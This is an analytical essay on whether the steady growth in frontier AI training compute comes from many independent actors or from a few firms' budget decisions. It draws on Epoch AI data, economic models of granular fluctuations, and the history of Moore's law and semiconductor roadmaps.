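# Whether frontier AI training compute growth reflects many actors or a few firms' decisions

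## What the training-compute trend measures and what it is made of

The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth that regular could come from many independent efforts averaging out, which is how people often explain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It could also come from a handful of companies that each decided to spend more every year.

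An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most comprehensive public database on training compute.

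A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it grows fivefold each year, it is 25 times as large after two years and 125 times as large after three. Its doubling time is 12 months × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 5.2 months. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Epoch AI gets its growth rates by fitting straight lines to the logarithm of training compute.

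### The final run and the rest of the bill

"Training compute" normally means the compute used in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Companies also need chips for research, including smaller test runs, failed attempts and generating artificial training data. They need more chips for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of the research and development figure, or roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's total spending on computing that year.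 They put the final runs' share of research and development compute spending at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but all three shares are low. By 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was dividing its computing about evenly between research and development and inference.

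A company's training compute can fall while its computing budget rises, as probably happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though its spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, a later stage of training that, among other things, teaches a model to reason through problems, and it applied post-training to a smaller model. The same analysis notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. The trend therefore tracks the largest runs, which don't always produce the best models.

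What counts as part of a training run is also somewhat arbitrary. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small one's total.

### How Epoch AI builds the trend

Some developers publish their training compute. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes several ways to work it out. One is to count operations from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training examples (for text, word fragments) × the number of passes over the data. Another starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that it trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak, the calculation is

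2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

When a company reveals neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can roughly estimate the training compute by comparing the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known.

Estimates of training compute can be far off. Epoch AI treats its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" ones to within 10, and "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4's, to within about 31. These errors have a smaller effect on the estimated growth rate. If someone calculated the rate from just two models five years apart, and one estimate was off by a factor of 3, a true rate of 5 times a year would come out as 4 or 6.2. Fitting a trend to dozens of models gives a more accurate rate, unless the errors change systematically over time.

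The choice of models matters more. Epoch AI's widest set for this purpose is the "notable" models. In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as notable if it was highly cited, set a record on a recognized test, was historically important or reached many users. Its current rules, in *Inclusion*, set a higher citation threshold and also admit any model above a certain training cost. Frontier models are a narrower set, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The figure Epoch AI now puts first, in *Trends in AI*, covers an even narrower set, the five largest language models at any time.

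| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier (top ten) | after 2018, to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Top five language models | since 2020, as of November 2026 | 5× | 4–6 |

The difference between these rates compounds. Over five years, training compute grows about 1,300-fold at 4.2 times a year and about 3,100-fold at 5 times a year.

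The set of notable models is extremely mixed. In 2023 it included both GPT-4, trained with about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and PeptideBERT, a biology model from Carnegie Mellon University trained with about 5×10¹⁶, some 400 million times less. A later fit by Epoch AI to 428 notable models gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 in its table of results, and the difference is a fair indication of the estimate's precision. Publication date accounts for only 60 percent of the variation in that fit. A trend through all notable models thus describes a whole research field, including universities, while a trend through the top ten or top five describes whoever is training the largest models at the time. People usually extend this second trend when they forecast what AI will be able to do.

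Growth in the frontier trend also slowed at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019, to the 4.2 times in the table. That figure excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero; including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch AI offers a possible explanation for the slowdown, though it says it is not confident in it. Until about 2018, researchers were running experiments that were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could scale up quickly with small clusters of chips. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this explanation is right, growth slowed when it began to depend on somebody paying for new machines.

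Compute growth also slowed among language models. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024, largely because they started far below the frontier and were catching up. The largest ones reached the frontier around the time of GPT-3, and their compute then grew about 5 times a year. This is a good reason to start the current trend in 2020, since an earlier start would mix catching up with growth at the frontier. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 would put the largest model at 1×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls within that range.

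### Thin data since early 2025

Epoch AI last updated the fivefold figure in November 2026, but much of the evidence is older. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed frontier models, whose developers don't disclose the details, are limited beyond early 2025. Epoch AI's list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, has compute estimates for Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, all from February 2025, and for Grok 4, from that July, but not for GPT-5. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would have passed 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, yet Epoch AI's summary still lists Grok 4, at a fifth of that, as the largest known run.

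That gap could mean that growth has slowed, or only that companies have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate training compute. Indirect evidence suggests continued growth, at least in the resources available. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, from which Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. But that total includes research and inference, and GPT-5 shows that having more chips does not always lead to a larger final training run. The rate of 5 times a year is best treated as well supported for 2020 to early 2025, and as a reasonable guess after that.

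### Chips, time and speed

One way to take the growth apart is physical. The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times how long they run, times how fast each one works. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.7 times a year, training time 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. The product is about 3.6, short of the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for some models lack one or more of these details. Among models with all three on record, the product grew 4.3 times a year. (The share of peak speed that chips actually reach may also have crept up, but Epoch AI had that number for only 22 models and left it out.)

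Logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum, which gives each factor a share of the growth. By this measure, more chips account for about 40 percent, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. When Epoch AI looked only at the five largest models, the share from more chips rose to 48 percent.

Training time is the factor with a visible limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models (here, the five largest) has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But a developer gains little from a run longer than about nine months, because a rival that starts later can overtake it with better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Developers could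 make up the difference with more chips, but they would have to spend more up front.

### Budgets and prices

The other way to take the growth apart is financial. Training compute is the money spent on it times the computing power that each dollar buys, its price-performance. The growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023, after inflation. New chips cost more than old ones, but their speed has risen much faster than their price. If compute grows 5 times a year, spending has to grow 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year. Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of training costs is close to this, at 3.5 times. In logarithms,

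ln 5 = ln 3.36 + ln 1.49, or 1.61 = 1.21 + 0.40,

and 1.21 is 75 percent of 1.61. About three quarters of the growth, then, is larger budgets, and one quarter is cheaper computing. A developer with a fixed budget would need four years of improving chips to get the fivefold increase that the trend delivers in one.

"Three quarters" is a rough number because the two inputs cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance figure runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Price-performance improved by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure also averages over all AI chips sold, using their peak speed on paper, rather than over the chips used in the largest training runs. For its work on training time, Epoch AI used a slower rate of improvement of 1.35 times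 a year, which raises the share due to budgets to about 81 percent. Depending on which ends of the two inputs' 90 percent intervals are combined, the share ranges from 63 to 83 percent.

An older cost estimate implies that budgets account for a lower share of compute growth. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) added up hardware, energy and staff costs and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Compared with the 4.2-fold annual growth in frontier compute after 2018, that would put the budget share at about 61 percent, although the two figures again come from different years and sets of models. More recent spending has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, though both figures include research and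 inference.

Budgets account for more than half of the growth in every one of these combinations. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If that cost grew 3.4 times a year, it would reach $1.7 billion after one year and between $5 and $6 billion after two. Developers get cheaper chips through the market whatever they decide, but someone has to approve a budget of that size, so it matters how many people or firms make that decision.

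## When many contributors make a trend steady

The number of people approving budgets matters only if a trend with many contributors is steadier than a trend with few. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006) argued that this is true of information technology in general, including Moore's law. He compared projects to gas molecules. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas very precisely because the movements of trillions of trillions of molecules average out. In his view, the outcome of a particular project is also unpredictable, but the results of a vast number of projects average out too. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, says that the dot-com boom and bust left no visible mark on his curve of US e-commerce revenue.

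The same reasoning suggests that the growth of training compute is fragile:

1. Trends such as Moore's law are steady because many independent contributions average out.
2. Frontier training compute has few contributors.
3. So frontier training compute is less steady than Moore's law, and more exposed to single events.

Each step of this argument can be challenged. Moore's law may be steady for a reason other than averaging, such as companies all working toward the same target. A handful of AI developers may reflect many more decisions than their number suggests, since investors, suppliers and customers all affect what a developer can spend. And a trend with few contributors can still be steady, depending on how closely they move together and how "steady" is defined.

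Averaging also explains only part of Moore's law. It removes noise around the growth rate, but something else has to keep that rate high. If thousands of projects each improved or worsened a chip at random, with no tendency either way, the total would be very smooth but flat.

### Equal firms and unequal firms

Economists worked out the mathematics of averaging to answer a different question, which is whether trouble at a single company can move a whole economy. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, starts with N firms whose growth rates vary independently. Each firm has the same volatility, σ, which is the standard deviation of its yearly growth rate, or roughly how far growth in a typical year lies from the firm's average. If firm i produces a share wᵢ of the total, its growth adds to the total's growth in proportion to wᵢ. The variance (the square of the standard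 deviation) of independent quantities adds up, and multiplying a quantity by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ². Therefore

variance of total growth = σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

When all firms are equal, every share is 1/N and the sum in brackets is N × 1/N² = 1/N. Taking the square root gives a volatility of

σ/√N.

A hundred equal firms together are thus a tenth as volatile as each one alone. Gabaix put σ, the volatility of a single firm, at 12 percent a year for large US companies. With a million equal firms, the volatility of the whole economy would be 12% / 1,000 = 0.012 percent, but actual output fluctuates by around 1 percent. Economists had therefore mostly looked for causes that affected every firm at once, such as wars, inflation or changes in policy.

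Real firms are far from equal. With unequal firms, the volatility of the total is σ√H, where H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Gabaix writes this volatility as σh and calls h the Herfindahl, but the name more commonly refers to the sum of squares, as in *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies* (di Giovanni and Levchenko, 2012). The effective number of firms is 1/H. If one firm has 91 percent of a market and nine others have 1 percent each, H is 0.83, the effective number of firms is 1.2, and the total is 91 percent as volatile as a single firm. With ten equal firms, the total would be 32 percent as volatile as a single firm.

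A large economy has so many firms that one might expect H to be tiny anyway. Gabaix showed that it isn't, because the distribution of firm sizes has a "fat tail", meaning that giant firms are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. US census data come close to Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third-largest a third as big, and so on. If the smallest of N firms has size 1, the largest has size N, and the total is

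N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ N ln N.

The largest firm's share is N divided by N ln N, or 1/ln N. The shares of the other leading firms shrink at the same rate, and these few firms account for nearly all of the sum of squares, so h also shrinks like 1/ln N.

1/ln N falls much more slowly than 1/√N. Going from a thousand firms to a million cuts 1/√N by a factor of 32 but only halves 1/ln N. In Gabaix's simulations of a million firms under Zipf's law, the median h was 12 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a million equal firms. By that measure, the million unequal firms average out only about as well as 69 equal ones. In the simulated networks of suppliers and customers in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026), volatility also falls more slowly than 1/√N as the networks grow.

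*The Role of Granularity in the Variance and Tail Probability* (Arata, 2020) traced the slow decline to the single largest firm. In an economy with fat-tailed firm sizes, the largest firm accounts for a substantial fraction of the variance no matter how many others join. If sizes followed Zipf's law exactly, that fraction would be 6/π², or about 61 percent. The presence of many firms in a market is therefore weak evidence that their ups and downs cancel out.

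### How much single firms move real economies

For the United States, Gabaix calculated h from each firm's sales divided by GDP and got 5.3 percent in 2008. Multiplying by the firms' volatility gives

12% × 5.3% = 0.63%.

This is the yearly volatility in the economy's productivity that independent shocks to firms would cause. Firms also use more labor and capital when they become more productive, so Gabaix multiplied the figure by 2.6 and got GDP volatility of 1.7 percent, about the size of ordinary business cycles. The average h across countries is 22 percent, so most economies should be considerably more exposed to their largest firms than the American economy is.

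He also tested the idea on data from 1951 to 2008. For each year, he took the 100 largest US firms outside energy and finance and measured how much faster or slower each firm's sales per worker grew than the group's average. He weighted these differences by the firms' sales relative to GDP and added them up. The result accounted for 24 to 48 percent of the variation in GDP growth, depending on how he controlled for industry conditions and how many earlier years he included. He summarizes this as about one third.

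In one of his cases, General Motors had a ten-week strike in 1970, and its sales per worker fell by about 20 percent relative to other large firms in its industry. GM's sales the year before had equaled 2.5 percent of GDP, so the strike directly reduced GDP by about 0.5 percent. GDP growth that year was 3 percentage points below its average, and the strike directly accounted for roughly a sixth of that shortfall.

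The one-third figure is probably too high. Gabaix calls the results provisional because an event that affects everyone, like a rise in the oil price, can hit the largest firms hardest and be mistaken for a problem specific to them. He also assumed that large firms are as volatile as small ones, but Yeh (2025), in *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship*, uses data on all US employers to show that the largest firms are the least volatile, which reduces their effect on the economy. Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues (2018), in *Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations*, accept that shocks to single firms can affect the whole economy but question whether changes in productivity are the right shocks to study.

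Differences between countries support the general idea without relying on Gabaix's way of isolating firm-specific shocks. Small countries have fewer firms and more volatile economies. Di Giovanni and Levchenko found that a typical country with 0.5 percent of world GDP, such as Poland or South Africa, is twice as volatile as the United States, and their model of the 50 largest economies reproduces the pattern from firm-specific shocks alone. In New Zealand, an extreme case, one dairy company, Fonterra, accounts for 20 percent of exports. Across 143 countries, an economy ten times as large is only about 1.4 times less volatile. If it simply had ten times as many independent firms of the same size, it would be 3.2 times less volatile. So more contributors steady the total, but much less than √N would suggest.

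For the purpose of averaging, a giant firm looks much closer to one contributor than to a hundred. A company with a hundred departments might average out internally, which would make five giant companies more like hundreds of small ones, but the evidence is mostly against this. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, found that among listed US companies volatility falls with size to the power of about 0.2. A firm 100 times as large is then 2.5 times less volatile, whereas full internal averaging would make it 10 times less volatile. Gabaix's explanation is that the parts of a firm are exposed to the same shocks. If Walmart doubles its number of stores, whatever affects Walmart affects the new stores too. Moran and colleagues also tested models in which a firm's size is concentrated in a few of its units, but these models predict very volatile firms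 more often than the data show, so the reason for the pattern remains unclear.

### Firms that move together

The reasoning so far depends on firms' growth rates varying independently. In Kurzweil's gas, the molecules' movements average out, but heating the container speeds up all of them, and adding more molecules doesn't average out that change.

The mathematics needs one more quantity, the correlation ρ between the growth rates of any two firms. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Each pair of different firms i and j now adds ρσ²wᵢwⱼ to the variance of the total, counting each pair in both orders. The shares add up to 1, so all the products wᵢwⱼ together, including each firm's product with itself, also add up to 1. The products of firms with themselves add up to H, which leaves 1 − H for the pairs. This gives the formula in Kim (2022), in *Aggregate Fluctuations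 from Clustered Micro Shocks*, for firms with equal volatility and equal correlations:

variance of total growth = σ² × [H + ρ(1 − H)].

The first term shrinks as firms become more numerous and more equal. The second grows toward ρ, and the total's volatility cannot fall below σ√ρ, however many firms there are. The table gives the volatility of the total as a multiple of one firm's volatility.

| Correlation between firms | Infinitely many tiny firms (H = 0) | 100 equal firms (H = 0.01) | A concentrated group (H = 0.22) |
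|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

An H of 0.22 corresponds to about 4.5 equal firms, and is roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for the total computing power of five leading AI developers at the end of 2025. If such firms moved independently, replacing them with infinitely many tiny ones would remove all of the volatility. At a correlation of 0.5, the same replacement would lower volatility only from 0.78σ to 0.71σ, or by 9 percent. When decisions are this correlated, the number of firms hardly matters, so having few contributors is only a weak reason to expect an unsteady trend. The correlation itself makes the trend unsteady, and would do so with many firms too.

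Even small correlations matter when there are many firms. Taking h to be 12 percent, as in Gabaix's simulations, Kim calculates that a correlation of about 0.015 adds as much variance as the firms' unequal sizes do. Gabaix measured average correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 among the 100 largest US firms and concluded that most of what happens to a firm is specific to it. That is true of individual firms, but their combined sales average 29 percent of GDP. At that weight, a correlation of 0.02 would add more than half as much variance to the total as concentration does, and 0.07 would add about twice as much. For US industries, Kim estimates that the share of GDP volatility due to correlated shocks rose from around 10 percent to 25 percent over two decades.

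Firms can move together without an outside event, because one firm's trouble can spread to its suppliers and customers. *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, 2014) found such links to be about three times as important for the economy as the direct effect of shocks to firms. Gabaix describes a model in which every shock starts in a single firm, yet over 90 percent of the variation in output looks like firms moving together. One company's decision may therefore have started the movement even when the correlation between firms is high.

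Correlations can also be negative, which makes a small group's total steadier. Suppose five equal firms compete for a fixed supply of chips, and whatever one firm gives up the others buy. The correlation between their growth rates is then −0.25, H is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0, so the total doesn't change however erratic each firm's growth is. Gabaix considered this possibility for the US economy and rejected it as the main explanation, because shocks that only shifted sales from one firm to another could not have helped to explain GDP. Such offsetting is more plausible in a market where a scarce input limits every firm.

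### Three things "stable" can mean

The formulas above are about the size of yearly fluctuations. A forecaster who asks whether a trend is stable may care more about what happens after a bad year, or about whether the trend could end. These are separate properties, and a model of technological progress in Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, helps to keep them apart. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock n:

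yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The same equation can describe the logarithm of training compute, with μ positive. Year-to-year noise is small when the shocks n are small, recovery is quick when a bad shock tends to lead to a good one that offsets it, and the risk of a lasting break is low when μ itself is unlikely to change.

If a trend that normally grows fivefold a year stands still for one year, it falls to a fifth of its previous path. If it then recovers quickly, it grows 25-fold the following year and rejoins that path. If it doesn't recover but the underlying growth rate μ is unchanged, it resumes fivefold growth and stays one year behind. If the pause marks a lasting break and growth continues at only twofold a year, the trend is at about an eightieth of its previous path three years after the pause.

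Farmer and Lafond tested their equation on 53 technologies by forecasting costs from past dates, using the data available at the time. It forecast better on average than the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms, especially over short periods. The straight-line method assumes that shocks fade, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's equation they accumulate, so the typical distance from the original line is at least three times as large after nine years as after one. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Transistor costs, for example, fell reliably over decades, by about 39 percent in a typical year, but annual falls anywhere between 23 and 52 percent were within one standard deviation. The 53 histories include several breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

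Whether a trend recovers depends partly on the kind of shock. The effects of strikes tend to reverse. In logarithmic terms, GM's sales fell by 31 percent in 1970 and rose by 36 percent in 1971, as customers who had waited bought their cars. Gabaix notes that the effect of launching a new model does not automatically reverse. Concentration may slow recovery as well as add noise. Daniele and Stuber (2023), in *The Micro-Origins of Business Cycles*, found that booms and slumps last longer in German cities where a few firms dominate, though a local labor market is very different from a global race to build AI.

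The risk of extreme events also has to be measured separately. Arata showed that when one firm is large enough, the chance of a very large movement in the total is essentially the chance of a very large shock to that firm. He calculated that in Japan, shocks to single firms would cause noticeable ordinary fluctuations in GDP but almost never a severe slump, because even the largest firm is too small relative to the economy. In a group of five firms, a shock to one could cause a severe drop in the total, because the average share is 20 percent, about eight times GM's sales relative to GDP before the 1970 strike.

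A comparison of three hypothetical groups of firms shows how misleading low noise can be. All the firms start with equal budgets. Each year, a firm has a 10 percent chance of holding its spending flat, and otherwise doubles it.

With 500 independent firms, about 50 pause in the first year, so total spending grows by about 90 percent, with a typical deviation of 1.3 percentage points. With five independent firms, average growth is the same but the typical deviation is 13 points. If the five firms instead match one another's decisions, their total spending grows by exactly 100 percent each year until all five pause in the same year and it doesn't grow at all.

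Until that year, the five firms in step have a smoother record than the 500 independent ones. The chance that they go five years without a pause is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the chance that they go ten is still 35 percent. A five-year record, about as long as the well-documented part of the current compute trend, is therefore too short to distinguish a group that will never stop from one that stops every tenth year on average. It also can't be used to estimate the firms' volatility for Kim's formula, because nothing has varied yet. If the pause turns out to be permanent, a trend that had shown no noise breaks for good without any warning in the data.

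A smooth curve for frontier compute is evidence of small year-to-year noise and little else. It is compatible with either many independent contributors or a few firms that watch each other closely. Distinguishing them requires looking at who decides how much compute to use, and why.

### A sum and a maximum

Herfindahl indexes and correlations describe sums over firms, such as GDP or the world's total stock of AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimates tripled in 2025. The frontier trend follows only the largest models. In its strictest form, it is the size of the largest training run to date, which is a maximum over firms.

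Suppose five firms carry out training runs of size 100, 90, 60, 40 and 10. The sum is 300 and the maximum is 100. If the leader drops out, the sum falls by a third but the maximum falls by only a tenth, to 90. If the smallest firm drops out or triples its run, the maximum doesn't change. But if the second-largest run had been only 20, losing the leader would have cut the maximum by 80 percent. H measures how unequal all the shares are, but the effect of losing the leader on the maximum depends on the gap between the leader and the next firm.

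A sum across firms is steady only when there are enough firms for their fluctuations to cancel. The largest training run can grow steadily with fewer, because it needs only one firm near the top to keep growing. If five firms are level and each has an independent 10 percent chance of pausing in a given year, the largest run fails to grow only if all five pause, a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the five always pause together, the chance is 1 in 10. If one firm is more than a year's growth ahead of the others, the largest run stops growing whenever that firm pauses, even if the others keep growing.

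## How far Moore's law was the work of many independent actors

Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that stays steady because it averages over the decisions of many independent actors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. In 1975, by then a co-founder of Intel, he projected that the doubling would slow to once every two years (Laws 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). Historians and people in the industry have explained the doubling in very different ways, and most of their explanations have little to do with averaging.

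### Technology or agreement

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks the trend comes from the technology itself. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), an essay on his website The Technium, he points out that several technologies followed such curves before anyone noticed. Hard-disk storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves of falling DNA-sequencing costs, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. The people improving these technologies therefore can't have been trying to keep up with a known curve. The improvement also has a physical cause. Making a transistor smaller also makes it faster, cheaper and more power-efficient, so engineers face few trade-offs. That would help to explain why the rate stayed high, which averaging cannot explain.

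Solar panel prices have fallen exponentially for decades, which weakens another of Kelly's arguments. He reasons that if belief in a curve were enough to produce one, solar panels would have had one too, since everyone would have gained from it, yet in 2009 he saw only slow progress.

Kelly concedes that people can change the speed of progress. IBM, which owned the patents, protected its profits by holding the improvement in hard-disk density to about 25 percent a year from 1956 until about 1990. When smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM raised its target to 60 percent, and by the late 1990s competition had pushed the rate above 100 percent. Even if the direction of progress is inevitable, forecasters also need to know its speed, which on Kelly's own evidence can depend on one firm's decision.

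The historian David Brock takes the opposite view and compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, according to *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the historian Cyrus Mody. In Brock's view, the chip industry's leading institutions in effect legislated it because they needed a common target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, so changing one means changing the tools and materials for the steps before and after it. Chipmakers also cut back their own long-range research and left it to toolmakers, universities and consortia. These organizations couldn't see everything the others were doing, but they could all aim for the same density by the same date. Mody adds that even chief executives felt locked in, because they believed their partners and competitors would keep to the target.

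### How a forecast became a deadline

At first Moore's law was only a forecast. Moore later recalled he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 figures. The industry made many incompatible kinds of chips, and if the few firms able to make a new kind ran late, the whole generation of chips could be delayed.

Japanese competition changed that. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government brought five large electronics companies together in a research program and paid 40 percent of its cost. They concentrated on memory chips, which were becoming a standard product that buyers chose largely on price. For the 64-kilobit memory chip, most American firms tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, but they ran into problems and were late. The Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years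 earlier. Of the American firms, only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips at enormous cost.

Being late was expensive because production costs fall quickly as volume rises, so the first sellers could cut their prices while a latecomer was still paying high start-up costs. Moving ahead of schedule was also risky, as the American firms had found. Each firm therefore did best by matching the pace it expected of the others, and by the mid-1980s people in the industry closely identified that pace with Moore's law.

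This episode is the best evidence that independent actors mattered. Most of the American firms had made the same mistake, and the chip would have been late if no one else had been able to make it. It arrived on time because firms in another country had chosen a different method. One group's success was enough, as it is for the largest training run, so the benefit of having many actors didn't come from averaging.

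Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, gives Moore himself a much larger role, arguing that he designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed suitable materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and established national and later international roadmaps. Lécuyer credits these efforts with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. According to Laws, Moore's 1965 article began as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to adopt the most advanced chips, which suggests a sales motive even then. But Moore recalled that his 1975 forecast had little influence, which fits less well with the idea that he designed the law as a tool from the start. His role in the 1990s is clearer, since he chaired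 the 1992 workshop that produced the industry's first 15-year roadmap.

### How a roadmap coordinates an industry

Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, describes a roadmap as a plan in which an industry agrees on its performance targets, the milestones for meeting them and a common path for research. About 200 people from American companies, universities and government worked on the one in 1992. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the process:

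1. The organizers set overall targets for each generation of chips. The smallest features would shrink from 0.5 micrometers in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998 and 0.10 in 2007.
2. Eleven working groups each took one area, such as lithography (printing the circuit pattern with light), wiring or packaging, and worked out what it would need for each generation.
3. The groups compared their requirements. The lithography group, for example, had to consult the groups for wiring and materials. Separate and joint sessions alternated until the groups agreed or the final session began.
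4. They divided up the cost. Lithography could account for 35 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, and metal layers and etching for 25 percent.
5. The organizers published the results worldwide, free of charge, and many organizations used them to plan their own development and investment. Two years later, the process started again.

A plan like this ties each firm's decisions to everyone else's. A maker of lithography machines that is ready two years early has few buyers, because the matching masks and light-sensitive coatings don't exist yet. If it is two years late, it holds up the firms that finished on time. So it makes sense for each firm to aim for the date it expects the others to meet, which all of them can look up in the roadmap.

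Complete independence among suppliers would be harmful here. Suppose a new generation needs ten kinds of tools and materials, each from a single supplier, and each supplier has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. With twenty suppliers it is 12 percent. The slowest supplier sets the date, so each additional required supplier makes a delay more likely, whereas in an average, errors cancel as contributors are added. A roadmap helps by giving early warning of steps that are falling behind, and backup suppliers also help. With two independent suppliers for each of the ten steps, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent.

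The participants couldn't choose any pace they liked. In 1991 a committee that Congress had established sponsored a plan to bring chips forward by about one generation, with features of 0.12 micrometers by 2000. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it would pay, and the 1992 roadmap put the same feature size in 2004. At the 1994 update, many experts doubted that the historical pace could continue for another 15 years. But Spencer and Seidel recall that the participants could not agree on how it would slow, so they continued to assume the historical pace. Competition could still speed up development. Kelly quotes Moore's recollection that once the industry had recognized its pace of one generation every three years, it started moving to one every two years, "to get a bit ahead of the competition."

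Roadmaps explain only part of the history, since the first ones for semiconductors date from 1987, when the trend was almost 30 years old. The physical gains from shrinking transistors and, from the late 1970s, competition in memory chips better explain the earlier decades.

### How steady the trend was

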